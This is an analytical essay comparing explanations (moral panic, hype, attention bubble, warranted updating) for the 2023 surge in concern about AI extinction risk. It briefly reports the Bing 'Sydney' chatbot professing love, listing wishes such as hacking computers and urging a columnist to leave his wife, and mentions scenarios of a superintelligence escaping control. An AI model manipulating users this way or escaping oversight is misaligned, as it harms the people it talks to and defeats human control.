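# Panic, Hype or Justified Alarm: Competing Explanations of the 2023 Surge in Concern about AI Risk

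## The 2023 surge and four ways of explaining it

The 2023 surge was a rapid rise in attention to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). It ran from the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 to an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Much of the discussion concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Until then mostly specialists had discussed that possibility, but within a few months newspapers, pollsters and prime ministers were discussing it too. Observers still disagree about why. Some see a moral panic, some a cycle of hype, and some a bubble of attention, while many of the people who gave the warnings see a sensible response to new evidence.

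The idea that AI could pose an existential risk was not new in 2023. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by 2012, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned newspaper readers about intelligent machines in 2014. An explanation of the 2023 surge therefore has to show why the idea suddenly reached a wider audience.

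### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little fanfare. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the chatbot "an early demo of what's possible", and the blogger Willison (2025) recalls OpenAI's Greg Brockman admitting in a later interview that nobody there had been "that enamored by it". The public adopted it at record speed. Early press coverage had little to do with extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and fierce critic of the later warnings, notes in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that the first articles were about copyright in AI-generated images and students who might cheat.

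In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours on 14 February. His column, republished in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023), says that the program called itself Sydney, listed dark wishes such as hacking computers, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system on purpose, that few users would ever have such a conversation, and that the program could write about these acts but not carry them out. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded that he was glad the conversation was happening in the open and that the company might limit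 the length of chats. Scott later called the column one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, according to Weiss-Blatt, who treats it as a turning point of the year.

In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked lawmakers for longer-term measures, including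 dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

Extinction was only one of the letter's concerns. Its rhetorical questions cover propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace us, and its footnotes cite research on the present harms of language models alongside books on superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers stressed that they did not want to halt AI research in general. The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and later more than 30,000. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the sharp criticism it drew from researchers of existing harms who thought it gave speculative dangers too much room. No pause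 followed, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its publication that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop the neural-network methods behind modern AI, had left Google. According to Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023), he left because he had concluded that machines might overtake human intelligence much earlier than he and other specialists had assumed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* lists Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger among those who had already voiced alarm, and observes that insiders' worries drew particular notice.

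On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", ranking that risk with "pandemics and nuclear war". The statement contains no call for a pause or a law, and no explanation of how extinction might happen. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) put the number of signatories above 350.

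Doubts appeared the same day. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority*, accepted that AI capabilities had leapt that year and that this had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that the danger was urgent enough to be a global priority.

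The British government convened the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The declaration does not use the word "extinction".

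### Three things that rose

The 2023 surge involved attention, stated concern and government activity, which are easy to confuse. An explanation of one may not explain another. For example, a strange newspaper column can draw millions of readers without influencing any ministers, and a small, well-connected group can persuade ministers while the public hardly notices.

Attention is how much people read, search and write about a matter at a given time. It can rise and fall within days, and it is the easiest part of the surge to document. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their abstract describes a tenfold rise, but the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six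 times as many. Even this smaller figure may be somewhat too high, because they gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They also found that the coverage tied AI more closely to danger after the launch.

However, both of their totals count articles about AI of any kind, so they can grow even if few of those articles concern catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles on short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition in policing, increased fastest. Articles on long-term risks increased only modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk. Attention to extinction was probably a modest share of the broader interest in the new products.

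Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and it usually changes more slowly than attention. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. An organisation with a cause to promote chose that poll, and a single poll cannot show that concern rose. Showing a rise would require putting the same question to comparable samples before and after the surge. Experts' signatures may not show a rise either. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers say that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously. If they were right about the difficulty, hundreds of names could appear in one day without anybody having changed their mind. Hinton did report a change of mind,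 so his case is more informative than most of the signatures.

Government activity covers what states announce, fund and build. Lazar and colleagues noted that by the end of May both 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document had mentioned extinction risk. After the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned a "State of the Science" report under Bengio. These steps fell far short of the moratorium that the pause letter had requested.

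### The four readings

A moral panic is a burst of shared alarm, out of proportion to the threat, about people or things portrayed as dangers to society's values. The term comes from sociology, and those who use it look for moral entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign to have something recognised as a threat and acted upon. Weiss-Blatt sees the 2023 surge as a moral panic. She attributes it to a network of organisations funded by effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most efficient ways of doing good, and to newspapers that then competed to run the most alarming headlines. By her count, effective altruists had given these organisations about half a billion dollars since 2014. Her article is polemical, and the funding is weaker evidence than she takes it to be. It can explain why organisations had letters and spokespeople ready when ChatGPT arrived, but it doesn't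 show whether their warnings were sound.

The hype explanation attributes the fear to inflated expectations. In a hype cycle, expectations for a technology rise beyond what it delivers, disappointment follows, and real uptake then comes more slowly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, said he saw no evidence of an existential threat and attributed most of AI's risks to people "believing the hype". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) adds that companies have a motive to spread alarm. They voluntarily release documents describing alarming behaviour by their own models, and such stories make their products look powerful, which is "the best advertising money can't buy".

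The attention-bubble reading explains the surge without relying on campaigners or salesmen. An attention bubble grows because others are already paying attention, and collapses when novelty or interest runs out. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service, gave a short version of this explanation in June 2023. She told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, for *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that there was no new evidence and that "ghost stories are contagious". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes the public moving on once people were using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

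Warranted updating means changing a belief by about as much as new evidence justifies. On this explanation, concern surged because ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the public and many experts that AI was progressing faster than they had realized. Hinton gave this kind of reason for changing his own view, saying that the machines had improved faster than he had thought possible. Supporters of this explanation need not believe that extinction is likely, only that the danger looked larger in May 2023 than it had a year before and that people raised their estimates by a reasonable amount.

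### How a belief spreads and whether it is justified

How a belief spread is a separate question from whether it was justified. If someone shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre and the audience panics, there may still be a fire. Careful argument can also spread a false belief if it starts from a mistaken premise. Showing that a belief spread by unreliable means, such as panic, therefore does not refute it, but the number of people who hold it is no longer a reason to trust it.

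Writers on the surge often skip this. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, does so openly. It says the question about the people giving the warnings is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why they make the claim at all. This inquiry can uncover real motives, but as an argument against the warnings it is circular, because it assumes they are false.

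The same text lists predicted catastrophes that failed to arrive, including a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. The text puts Covid-19's toll at 7 million over three years. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used the pandemic to make the opposite point in his organisation's press release, citing it as a danger that the public was not aware of until it came. Both points can be right, since the forecast overstated the scale and the lack of preparation was real. Whether alarm is justified is usually a matter of degree, and depends largely on disproportion, the gap between the size of a reaction and the size of the threat.

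The four readings do not all answer the same question. The attention-bubble reading explains only how concern spread, so someone could accept it fully and still think AI dangerous. Whittaker's remark that there was no new evidence is a further claim that needs its own support. The moral-panic reading combines an account of how concern spread with a judgement that it was disproportionate, so anyone who alleges a panic needs to estimate the threat. The hype reading depends on a judgement about what the technology can do. On the warranted-updating reading, the rise in concern was justified and the evidence caused it.

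The readings can therefore be combined. Evidence may have persuaded Hinton, newspapers may have repeated him because he made a good story, companies may have found the publicity useful, and a funded organisation may have collected the signatures. Weiss-Blatt combines three of these elements, since she thinks overblown promises about AI helped to inflate the fears and headlines then prompted more headlines. The useful question is how much each contributed, and to which of the three rises.

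We can compare the explanations by asking what each leads us to expect that the others do not. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Company heads signed the extinction statement, for example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would sign with probability 0.8 if fear were good advertising and 0.6 if they sincerely believed the warning. The ratio is about 1.3, so the signatures barely help us choose between these explanations, although both sides have emphasized them. The absence of Meta's leaders may be slightly stronger evidence. If talk of extinction were simply good advertising, we would expect a company with its own AI products to want some of the publicity. But Meta may also have feared the regulation that such talk could bring, so its leaders' absence does not settle much either.

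Better tests come from cases where the explanations predict different things. If the surge was mainly a bubble, attention should fall as the novelty wears off, whatever AI systems go on to do. If it was a product of hype, people should become disappointed with the technology itself, and their fear should fade as the sales talk does. If it was a panic, concern should follow the efforts of campaigners and the press more closely than changes in the danger. If people were responding to evidence, concern among the well informed should persist after press coverage declines, rise again when systems do something new and dangerous, and fall when the news is reassuring.

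## Moral panic: the sociological model and how far 2023 fits it

People often use "moral panic" for any overreaction, but sociologists define it by a sequence of stages and a list of criteria, so we can check the label against the events of 2023. We leave two criteria to later sections: whether the alarm subsided quickly, which takes several years of data to answer, and whether it exceeded the threat, which requires an estimate of the threat. We test the others here.

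### Cohen's model and the five criteria

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the model in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to two 1960s youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. At Easter 1964 some of them scuffled and broke windows in the seaside resort of Clacton. National newspapers described something close to an invasion, and similar reports followed gatherings at other resorts on later holidays.

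Cohen divided the reaction into five stages. In the first, people come to see an event or a group as a threat to society's values or interests, as they did after Clacton. In the second, the mass media present the threat in a simplified form. Reporters exaggerated the violence, predicted worse at the next holiday, and treated certain clothes and hairstyles as symbols of trouble. In the third, the public becomes anxious. Cohen found that people at first distrusted the newspaper accounts but later believed them. In the fourth, politicians, editors, religious leaders and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities act. Police and magistrates dealt severely with young people at the resorts, and Parliament raised the penalties for malicious damage. In the last stage, the problem disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

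Folk devils are the people whom moral entrepreneurs campaign against. Cohen thought that the label could change the people given it, because young people treated as gang members sometimes began to act like gang members. A moral panic can start from a real problem, and Cohen did not claim that the fighting was imaginary. The error lies in exaggerating how serious, typical or inevitable the problem is.

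In the 1990s Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda replaced the stages with five criteria. Concern about the behaviour of some group must be heightened, which can be seen in polls, press coverage and lobbying. Hostility towards that group must also be present, dividing people into "us" and "them". There must be at least some agreement, in society as a whole or in parts of it, that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault. The concern must be out of proportion to the harm. Finally, the panic must be volatile, erupting suddenly and then subsiding.

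The events of 2023 fit Cohen's stages easily. ChatGPT and the Sydney conversation set off the alarm, newspapers dramatised them, scientists signed warnings, and governments met at Bletchley Park. But societies go through much the same steps when they face a real danger. After a new virus appears, newspapers cover it heavily, people worry, experts recommend measures and parliaments pass them. Cohen's last stage covers both fading and worsening, so hardly any outcome could contradict it. A fit with the stages is therefore about as probable if the alarm was sound as if it was a panic, and barely helps to decide between the two. The criteria are more useful, since a justified alarm could easily lack a hated group or a consensus.

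### Weiss-Blatt's case for a panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt bases her case on press coverage, money and the way campaigners chose their words. She starts in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Newspapers were sceptical then, but she argues that by the following spring they were competing to frighten their readers. In her April 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she mocks British tabloid headlines such as "Attack of the psycho chatbot". She was more troubled when prestigious outlets joined in. The New York Times printed an essay arguing that AI would master us if we did not master it. In Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In her view, the competition peaked with Time's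 cover of 12 June 2023, "The End of Humanity".

Her second element is the campaigners and their funders. In her year-end article for Techdirt, she traced both of the year's open letters to organisations with a few rich backers. She attributed over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, and nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk. Her total of half a billion dollars for the whole network excluded grants for work on more immediate concerns such as privacy, disinformation and the labour market. That autumn, she added a third element in her newsletter, AI Panic, reporting that campaign groups had surveyed people to find out which descriptions of AI risk worried them most.

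She developed the argument with two policy analysts, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which published their paper, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). They call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics, which they define, following an earlier article by Thierer, as intense public, political and academic responses to the emergence or use of a technology. They grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are levelheaded. They object to appeals to fear and inflated threats, which they think push lawmakers towards rules that would stifle useful inventions.

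They list several signs of the technopanic mentality. These include quasi-religious language about godlike machines and the end times, and repeated references to films such as The Terminator, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings against the machines. Other signs are calls for sweeping state control and silence about its downsides. Their examples include Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist who compared the development of AI to biting the apple in Eden, and Michael Cuenco, a magazine editor who proposed an indefinite ban. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel fits the label best, because he accepted it. He wrote that people "need to panic about AI" because they cannot deal with a danger to the whole species without getting worked up.

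The definition is too broad, however. It covers intense responses to a technology whether they are right or wrong, so the public reaction to thalidomide would also count as a technopanic. The charge of exaggeration rests on the separate list of signs, most of which concern style. But someone can describe a real danger in biblical language or an imaginary one in sober prose. The eight examples were chosen for being extreme, so they show that extreme rhetoric existed but not how common it was.

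### Campaigners also warn of real dangers

The campaigners' funding does little to show that the alarm was unfounded. People who sincerely believe in a danger and have resources usually organise, so we would expect to find a funded network with tested messages whether or not the danger was real. Anti-smoking charities raise funds, hire spokespeople, lobby legislators and test which cigarette-packet warnings frighten smokers most, and smoking does cause cancer. Funding would be stronger evidence if it came from people who profit from the alarm, or if the recipients had changed their views to get it. Weiss-Blatt thinks that some campaigners do make a living from the alarm, and calls this "Panic-as-a-Business". But Yudkowsky and other leading figures already held their views long before 2023, at a time when the subject attracted little interest, and the donors she names were giving money away.

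The funding does not explain the timing well either. By Weiss-Blatt's own account, it began in 2014, and most of the organisations were in place when newspapers dismissed Lemoine's claims in summer 2022. A more obvious explanation for the surge the following spring is that millions of people could by then use a capable chatbot themselves. The network may still have determined what kind of alarm followed. If nearly all the half-billion went to work on extinction, that risk would have had more full-time advocates in 2023 than privacy or jobs, whatever their relative importance. This is a fair complaint about the balance of the debate, even if the extinction risk is real.

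The figure of nearly 90 percent for Musk's share of the funding also needs qualifying. It resembles the one in her April article, which reported that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues later described Musk as the main funder only until 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, then gave the institute $665.8 million in a joke cryptocurrency. So although Musk signed the institute's pause letter, he was probably no longer its main funder when it was published.

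The technopanic paper is also a work of advocacy. Two of its authors worked for policy organisations, and it ends with recommendations to lawmakers. If paid advocacy discredited a warning, it would also discredit the paper's warning against panic.

### Who was the folk devil?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's second criterion requires an enemy. In 2023 there were at least three candidates.

The machines are the most obvious candidates for folk devils. Tabloids wrote about psycho chatbots and used killer robots to illustrate the danger, much as reporters had once used scooters to signify trouble. Cohen's folk devils, however, were people whom their neighbours could blame, shun and punish, whereas a bad reputation does not matter to a chatbot. The best-known campaigners also denied that the machines were wicked. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, wrote that a superintelligence would probably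 drive humanity extinct because it was competent and had the wrong goals, and that it need not be evil or conscious to do so. Many people may have imagined a villain anyway, but the campaigners' argument was closer to a warning about dangerous design.

The AI companies are a better candidate for the folk devil, because they are made up of people and the campaigners did blame them. The pause letter accused laboratories of an out-of-control race, and Hoel suggested that activists vandalise the offices of Microsoft and OpenAI. In Goode and Ben-Yehuda's account, though, folk devils appear weak and disorganised, and the AI companies were neither. Their chief executives met officials at the White House in May 2023, while the alarm was at its height. Several of them also signed the extinction statement, so some of the people being blamed were helping to raise the alarm.

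The third candidate is the people who gave the warnings. Weiss-Blatt's April article in Techdirt includes a seven-item checklist for spotting an "AI doomer", with items such as too much science fiction, a lack of evidence, and a wish for other people's money. She concludes that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, meet all seven, and she compares doomers to a doomsday cult. Commenters suggested more names for the list. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to tell from an "apocalyptic religion". Of the three cases, this is the closest to how people talked about the Mods and Rockers, because critics describe a small subculture by its tastes and supposed motives and treat its most extreme member as typical.

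That does not make the reaction to doomers a moral panic, because the hostility came mainly from people who followed technology closely, and the doomers had rich backers and were invited to speak to legislators. But it complicates the original charge. The criterion of hostility fits 2023 poorly because anger was divided among machines, companies and critics of the companies, and the angriest people disagreed about which was the threat.

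Moral entrepreneurs, by contrast, are easy to find. Yudkowsky said that he had expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void, but that people listened and he "doubled down". Tegmark celebrated the extinction threat "going mainstream". Both campaigned openly to have something recognised as a danger, which is all the term requires, whether or not they were right.

### Consensus

Whether there was a consensus may depend on whether one looks at public or expert opinion. A poll cited by the Center for AI Safety found that most Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, but agreeing with so broad a statement does not amount to sharing a belief about who or what is to blame. On the day of the extinction statement, Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours declared that AI extinction fears had "largely won the public debate". Weiss-Blatt quotes this as evidence of the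 panic, but Wiblin was a supporter celebrating a success rather than a neutral judge.

Experts disagreed in public from the start. LeCun called the rhetoric of doomers dangerous and unethical. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their competitors. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, called those who warned of doom a loud but fringe group, even within machine learning. Researchers who study AI's present harms objected for a different reason. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the extinction statement looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from people it was already hurting. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on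 AI ethics, mocked the idea that only those who build a deadly technology are fit to deal with it.

These critics were also worried about AI. They agreed with the campaigners that AI companies needed watching, and some wanted strict rules. A survey question about only whether AI was dangerous would have grouped Bender with Yudkowsky, whose priorities she rejected.

Even the signatories of the pause letter did not all agree with it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a study by Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who asked early signatories why they signed. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and many worried more about current problems. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that he "disagreed with almost every line". Weiss-Blatt takes this as evidence that the letter created a false impression of mass fear. She is probably right that the number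 of signatures overstated how many people feared extinction. But because most of the interviewed signatories did not share that fear, the study weakens the panic reading as an account of what these experts believed, while supporting its complaint about how the press reported them.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only a minimum of consensus in some segment of society, so someone determined to call 2023 a moral panic could find it among AI safety researchers or within the British government. That would be a much smaller panic than the one Weiss-Blatt describes. It would also differ from Cohen's case, in which the Mods and Rockers had few defenders of any standing. In 2023 the sceptics included one of the best-known scientists in the field and a professor at a leading university, and journalists quoted them on the day the extinction statement appeared.

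### Was the news mostly alarmist?

Several teams have measured the tone of AI news, and their results only partly support Weiss-Blatt. Before ChatGPT, the coverage was mostly optimistic. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covers 30 years of New York Times articles, which paid raters scored for optimism or pessimism. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, and both kinds multiplied after 2009.

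The largest study that covers the surge found few negative articles. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered 24,827 English-language articles about generative AI and large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. A program classified 66 percent of them as neutral and 28 percent as positive, which leaves about 6 percent negative. Articles on regulation and security, which would include most warnings of catastrophe, were less positive and often rated between neutral and negative. They made up 16 percent of the total and surged in early May 2023, just after the White House meeting.

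These figures probably understate the alarm. Two press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied about an eighth of the articles, and companies don't usually issue negative announcements about their own products. The program was trained on tweets to judge sentiment, and was right about three times in four on a test set of tweets. It also measured tone, which is slightly different from alarm, since an article can report in neutral language that scientists fear human extinction.

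Ryazanov and colleagues came closer to measuring alarm. Their software tagged each sentence that mentioned AI with the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a person at risk, and they selected the tags connected with danger, crime, weapons or deception. The share of articles with at least one such tag rose from 37.7 percent in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8 percent in the six months after. The share of warnings among all tags tripled. Two researchers then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 percent of those from after, and the other in 31 percent and 67.5 percent. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

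Coverage did become more alarmed, and the study describes a shift to a much more alarmist story. But more than half of the articles in the second period still had no danger tag, and the tags covered scams and exam cheating as well as doom. Application-specific dangers such as fraud drove much of the increase. In Sweden, most articles made no central argument about risk. On these figures, the typical AI article of early 2023 was about a product, a company or education.

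These counts do not refute one part of Weiss-Blatt's case, because the studies weight every article equally, regardless of how many people read it. Steve Rose, an editor at The Guardian, reported that his paper's feature on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. Ian Hogarth's Financial Times column calling for a slower race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's site that day. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out outlets that require a subscription, including the New York Times, where several of Weiss-Blatt's main examples appeared. What people read may therefore have been a good deal more frightening than what newspapers printed. However, the readership figures come from two posts by people promoting their own pieces, and none of the studies measured readership.

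### A panic without a folk devil

The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar foresaw much of this trouble in a 2001 article in the British Journal of Sociology. He thought the moral-panic model worked for alarms about the supposed moral failings of people with little power, such as unruly youths, but that anxieties about nuclear, chemical, environmental and medical hazards followed a different pattern. Rival interest groups fight over scientific claims that are hard to settle, and suspicion tends to fall on powerful institutions, so the authorities struggle to direct the alarm at a convenient outsider. Ungar also doubted that sociologists could call such fears exaggerated when the size of the hazard was in dispute.

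The dispute over AI in 2023 looks much more like the hazards Ungar describes than the seaside disturbances Cohen studied. Experts were divided, the suspects were rich corporations, and there was no agreed way to settle whether a future system might escape human control. Ungar's argument suggests that anyone who thinks people exaggerated the danger in 2023 needs an explanation other than moral panic. It does not show that the fears were reasonable, because people can exaggerate a technological danger as easily as a moral one.

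Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, try to adapt the model instead. They accept that AI alarm departs from Cohen's pattern in two ways. They think its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, whereas Cohen's moral entrepreneurs were outsiders attacking other people's behaviour. Its villain is also an imaginary, all-powerful version of a commercial product rather than a group of real people. They call this an inversion, in which executives warn that their creation could destroy civilisation while asking for investment, subsidised energy and lighter environmental oversight to build it faster than China does.

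The paper argues that the inverted panic serves a purpose, as older panics did. It draws on Stuart Hall, who argued with colleagues in the 1970s that alarm about muggers in Britain had diverted public frustration from deeper economic and political failures. In the paper's view, talk of rogue superintelligence diverts frustration from strained power grids, low-paid labour and the use of artists' work without permission. Such talk can also justify costly licensing rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The paper puts part of the blame on the term "AI", which covers systems with little in common, and argues that protesters who denounce "AI" as a single menace repeat the companies' picture of one powerful agent.

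This describes some of 2023 better than the original model does, because it can account for company heads signing a statement about extinction. It is less accurate about who led the alarm. One non-profit wrote the pause letter, another wrote the extinction statement, and Hinton spoke out after leaving his company. The people in the technopanic paper's list of extreme rhetoric were columnists, academics, editors and heads of non-profits, and none ran an AI company. Sam Altman had spoken of "lights out for all of us" by January 2023, so executives did contribute early, but on this record they were not the main source. The two versions of the panic reading therefore disagree about who the moral entrepreneurs were. Weiss-Blatt describes mostly outsiders with philanthropic money, while Luccioni and LaCroix describe insiders with something to sell.

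Luccioni and LaCroix also apply the word "panic" to very different people. Their introduction describes protests against data centres, students who boo speeches about AI, and fights over automation at work, and they regard many of the anxieties behind these as genuine and justified. Their central section is about executives' predictions of extinction. The two groups mostly have different concerns, so if both are part of one panic, it is hard to say what the panickers believe. The paper is a theoretical essay and includes no measurements of its own. The handful of headlines it uses to illustrate the alarm show that such coverage existed, but not that companies produced it.

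A larger difficulty is that little of Cohen's model remains. Cohen explained why a minor disturbance had caused a national scandal. Respectable people confirmed their own values by condemning a weak group, and newspapers and officials helped them. In Luccioni and LaCroix's version there is no weak group, and the accused themselves promote the alarm. That leaves heavy press coverage and a judgement that the fear is excessive. A model that allows outsiders or insiders as promoters, and people or software as villains, could describe almost any alarm, so in likelihood terms no particular alarm can give it much support.

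Events could still contradict one claim in the inverted version, that the makers spread fear because they profit from it. If that is true, they should tone down their warnings when the warnings start to reduce sales or invite rules they oppose. This claim is about commercial motives, and one could test it without the concept of folk devils.

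## The argument from past technology panics

A simpler version of the panic reading, which does without folk devils, holds that people have greeted nearly every important technology with alarm, that the alarm has nearly always been mistaken, and that the 2023 surge was the latest example. Several writers made this argument during the surge or soon after it, and two of them turned it into a forecast. These writers are right that many past alarms look silly now, but it is harder to say how much those alarms can tell us about a new one.

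### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro make the most explicit version of this argument in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, which the Center for Data Innovation published on 1 May 2023. The centre belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants public policy to speed up innovation. Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages.

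In the stage called Trusting Beginnings, only inventors and specialists know the new tool. Fear is low, although a few alarmists already warn about it. During Rising Panic, fears spread through campaign networks to policymakers, who repeat them in hearings and draft laws. Older industries that feel threatened often lead the opposition, and journalists compete to print the most outrageous claim, until the panic reaches its "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, people adopt the tool and notice that many of the predicted harms have not happened. Alarmists keep issuing warnings, but scandals and new features now cause only "micropanics". By the Moving On stage, the tool is ordinary, people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists have found a newer technology to worry about.

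Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film, each of which, like generative AI, made a new kind of content cheap and plentiful. Newspapers blamed dime novels when boys ran away from home, and in the 1920s they blamed jazz for suicides and at least one murder. In 1916 Britain's Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of a rise in juvenile crime to the cinema, but in 1932 he told Parliament there would probably be more crime without it.

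Grady and Castro placed generative AI at Rising Panic, "not yet at the height of hysteria" but heading there. ITIF's press release was titled *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*. Grady and Castro therefore expected fear to keep growing for a while after May 2023, peak, and then decline as the public became familiar with the tools and their benefits. Campaigners would continue to warn, but fewer people would listen, apart from brief flare-ups, and eventually people would stop believing them.

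Grady and Castro gave no dates for their forecast and named no measure of fear. Their histories allow for a very long wait, since monks were complaining about printing in the fifteenth century and Grady and Castro put the height of hysteria over novels between 1863 and 1897. The phonograph dates from 1877, and they end the panic over recorded sound in the 1940s. The panic over film took less than 40 years to pass. Because the wait can be so long, and any rebound in fear can be counted as a micropanic, the forecast is almost impossible to disprove as it stands. We can still check the mechanism behind it. If familiarity reduces fear, regular users of AI should worry less than other people, and average worry should fall as use spreads. Polls since 2023 provide evidence on both points. A later article in The Ripon Forum still applied the cycle to AI, and its author thought that inflated expectations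 about technology are now mostly about how bad things will get.

Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to pass no new rules aimed at generative AI until the final stage, so their advice depends on their forecast that fear will subside. If it never does, lawmakers would wait indefinitely. If it subsides because people are bored, lawmakers would be free to act only once voters have lost interest.

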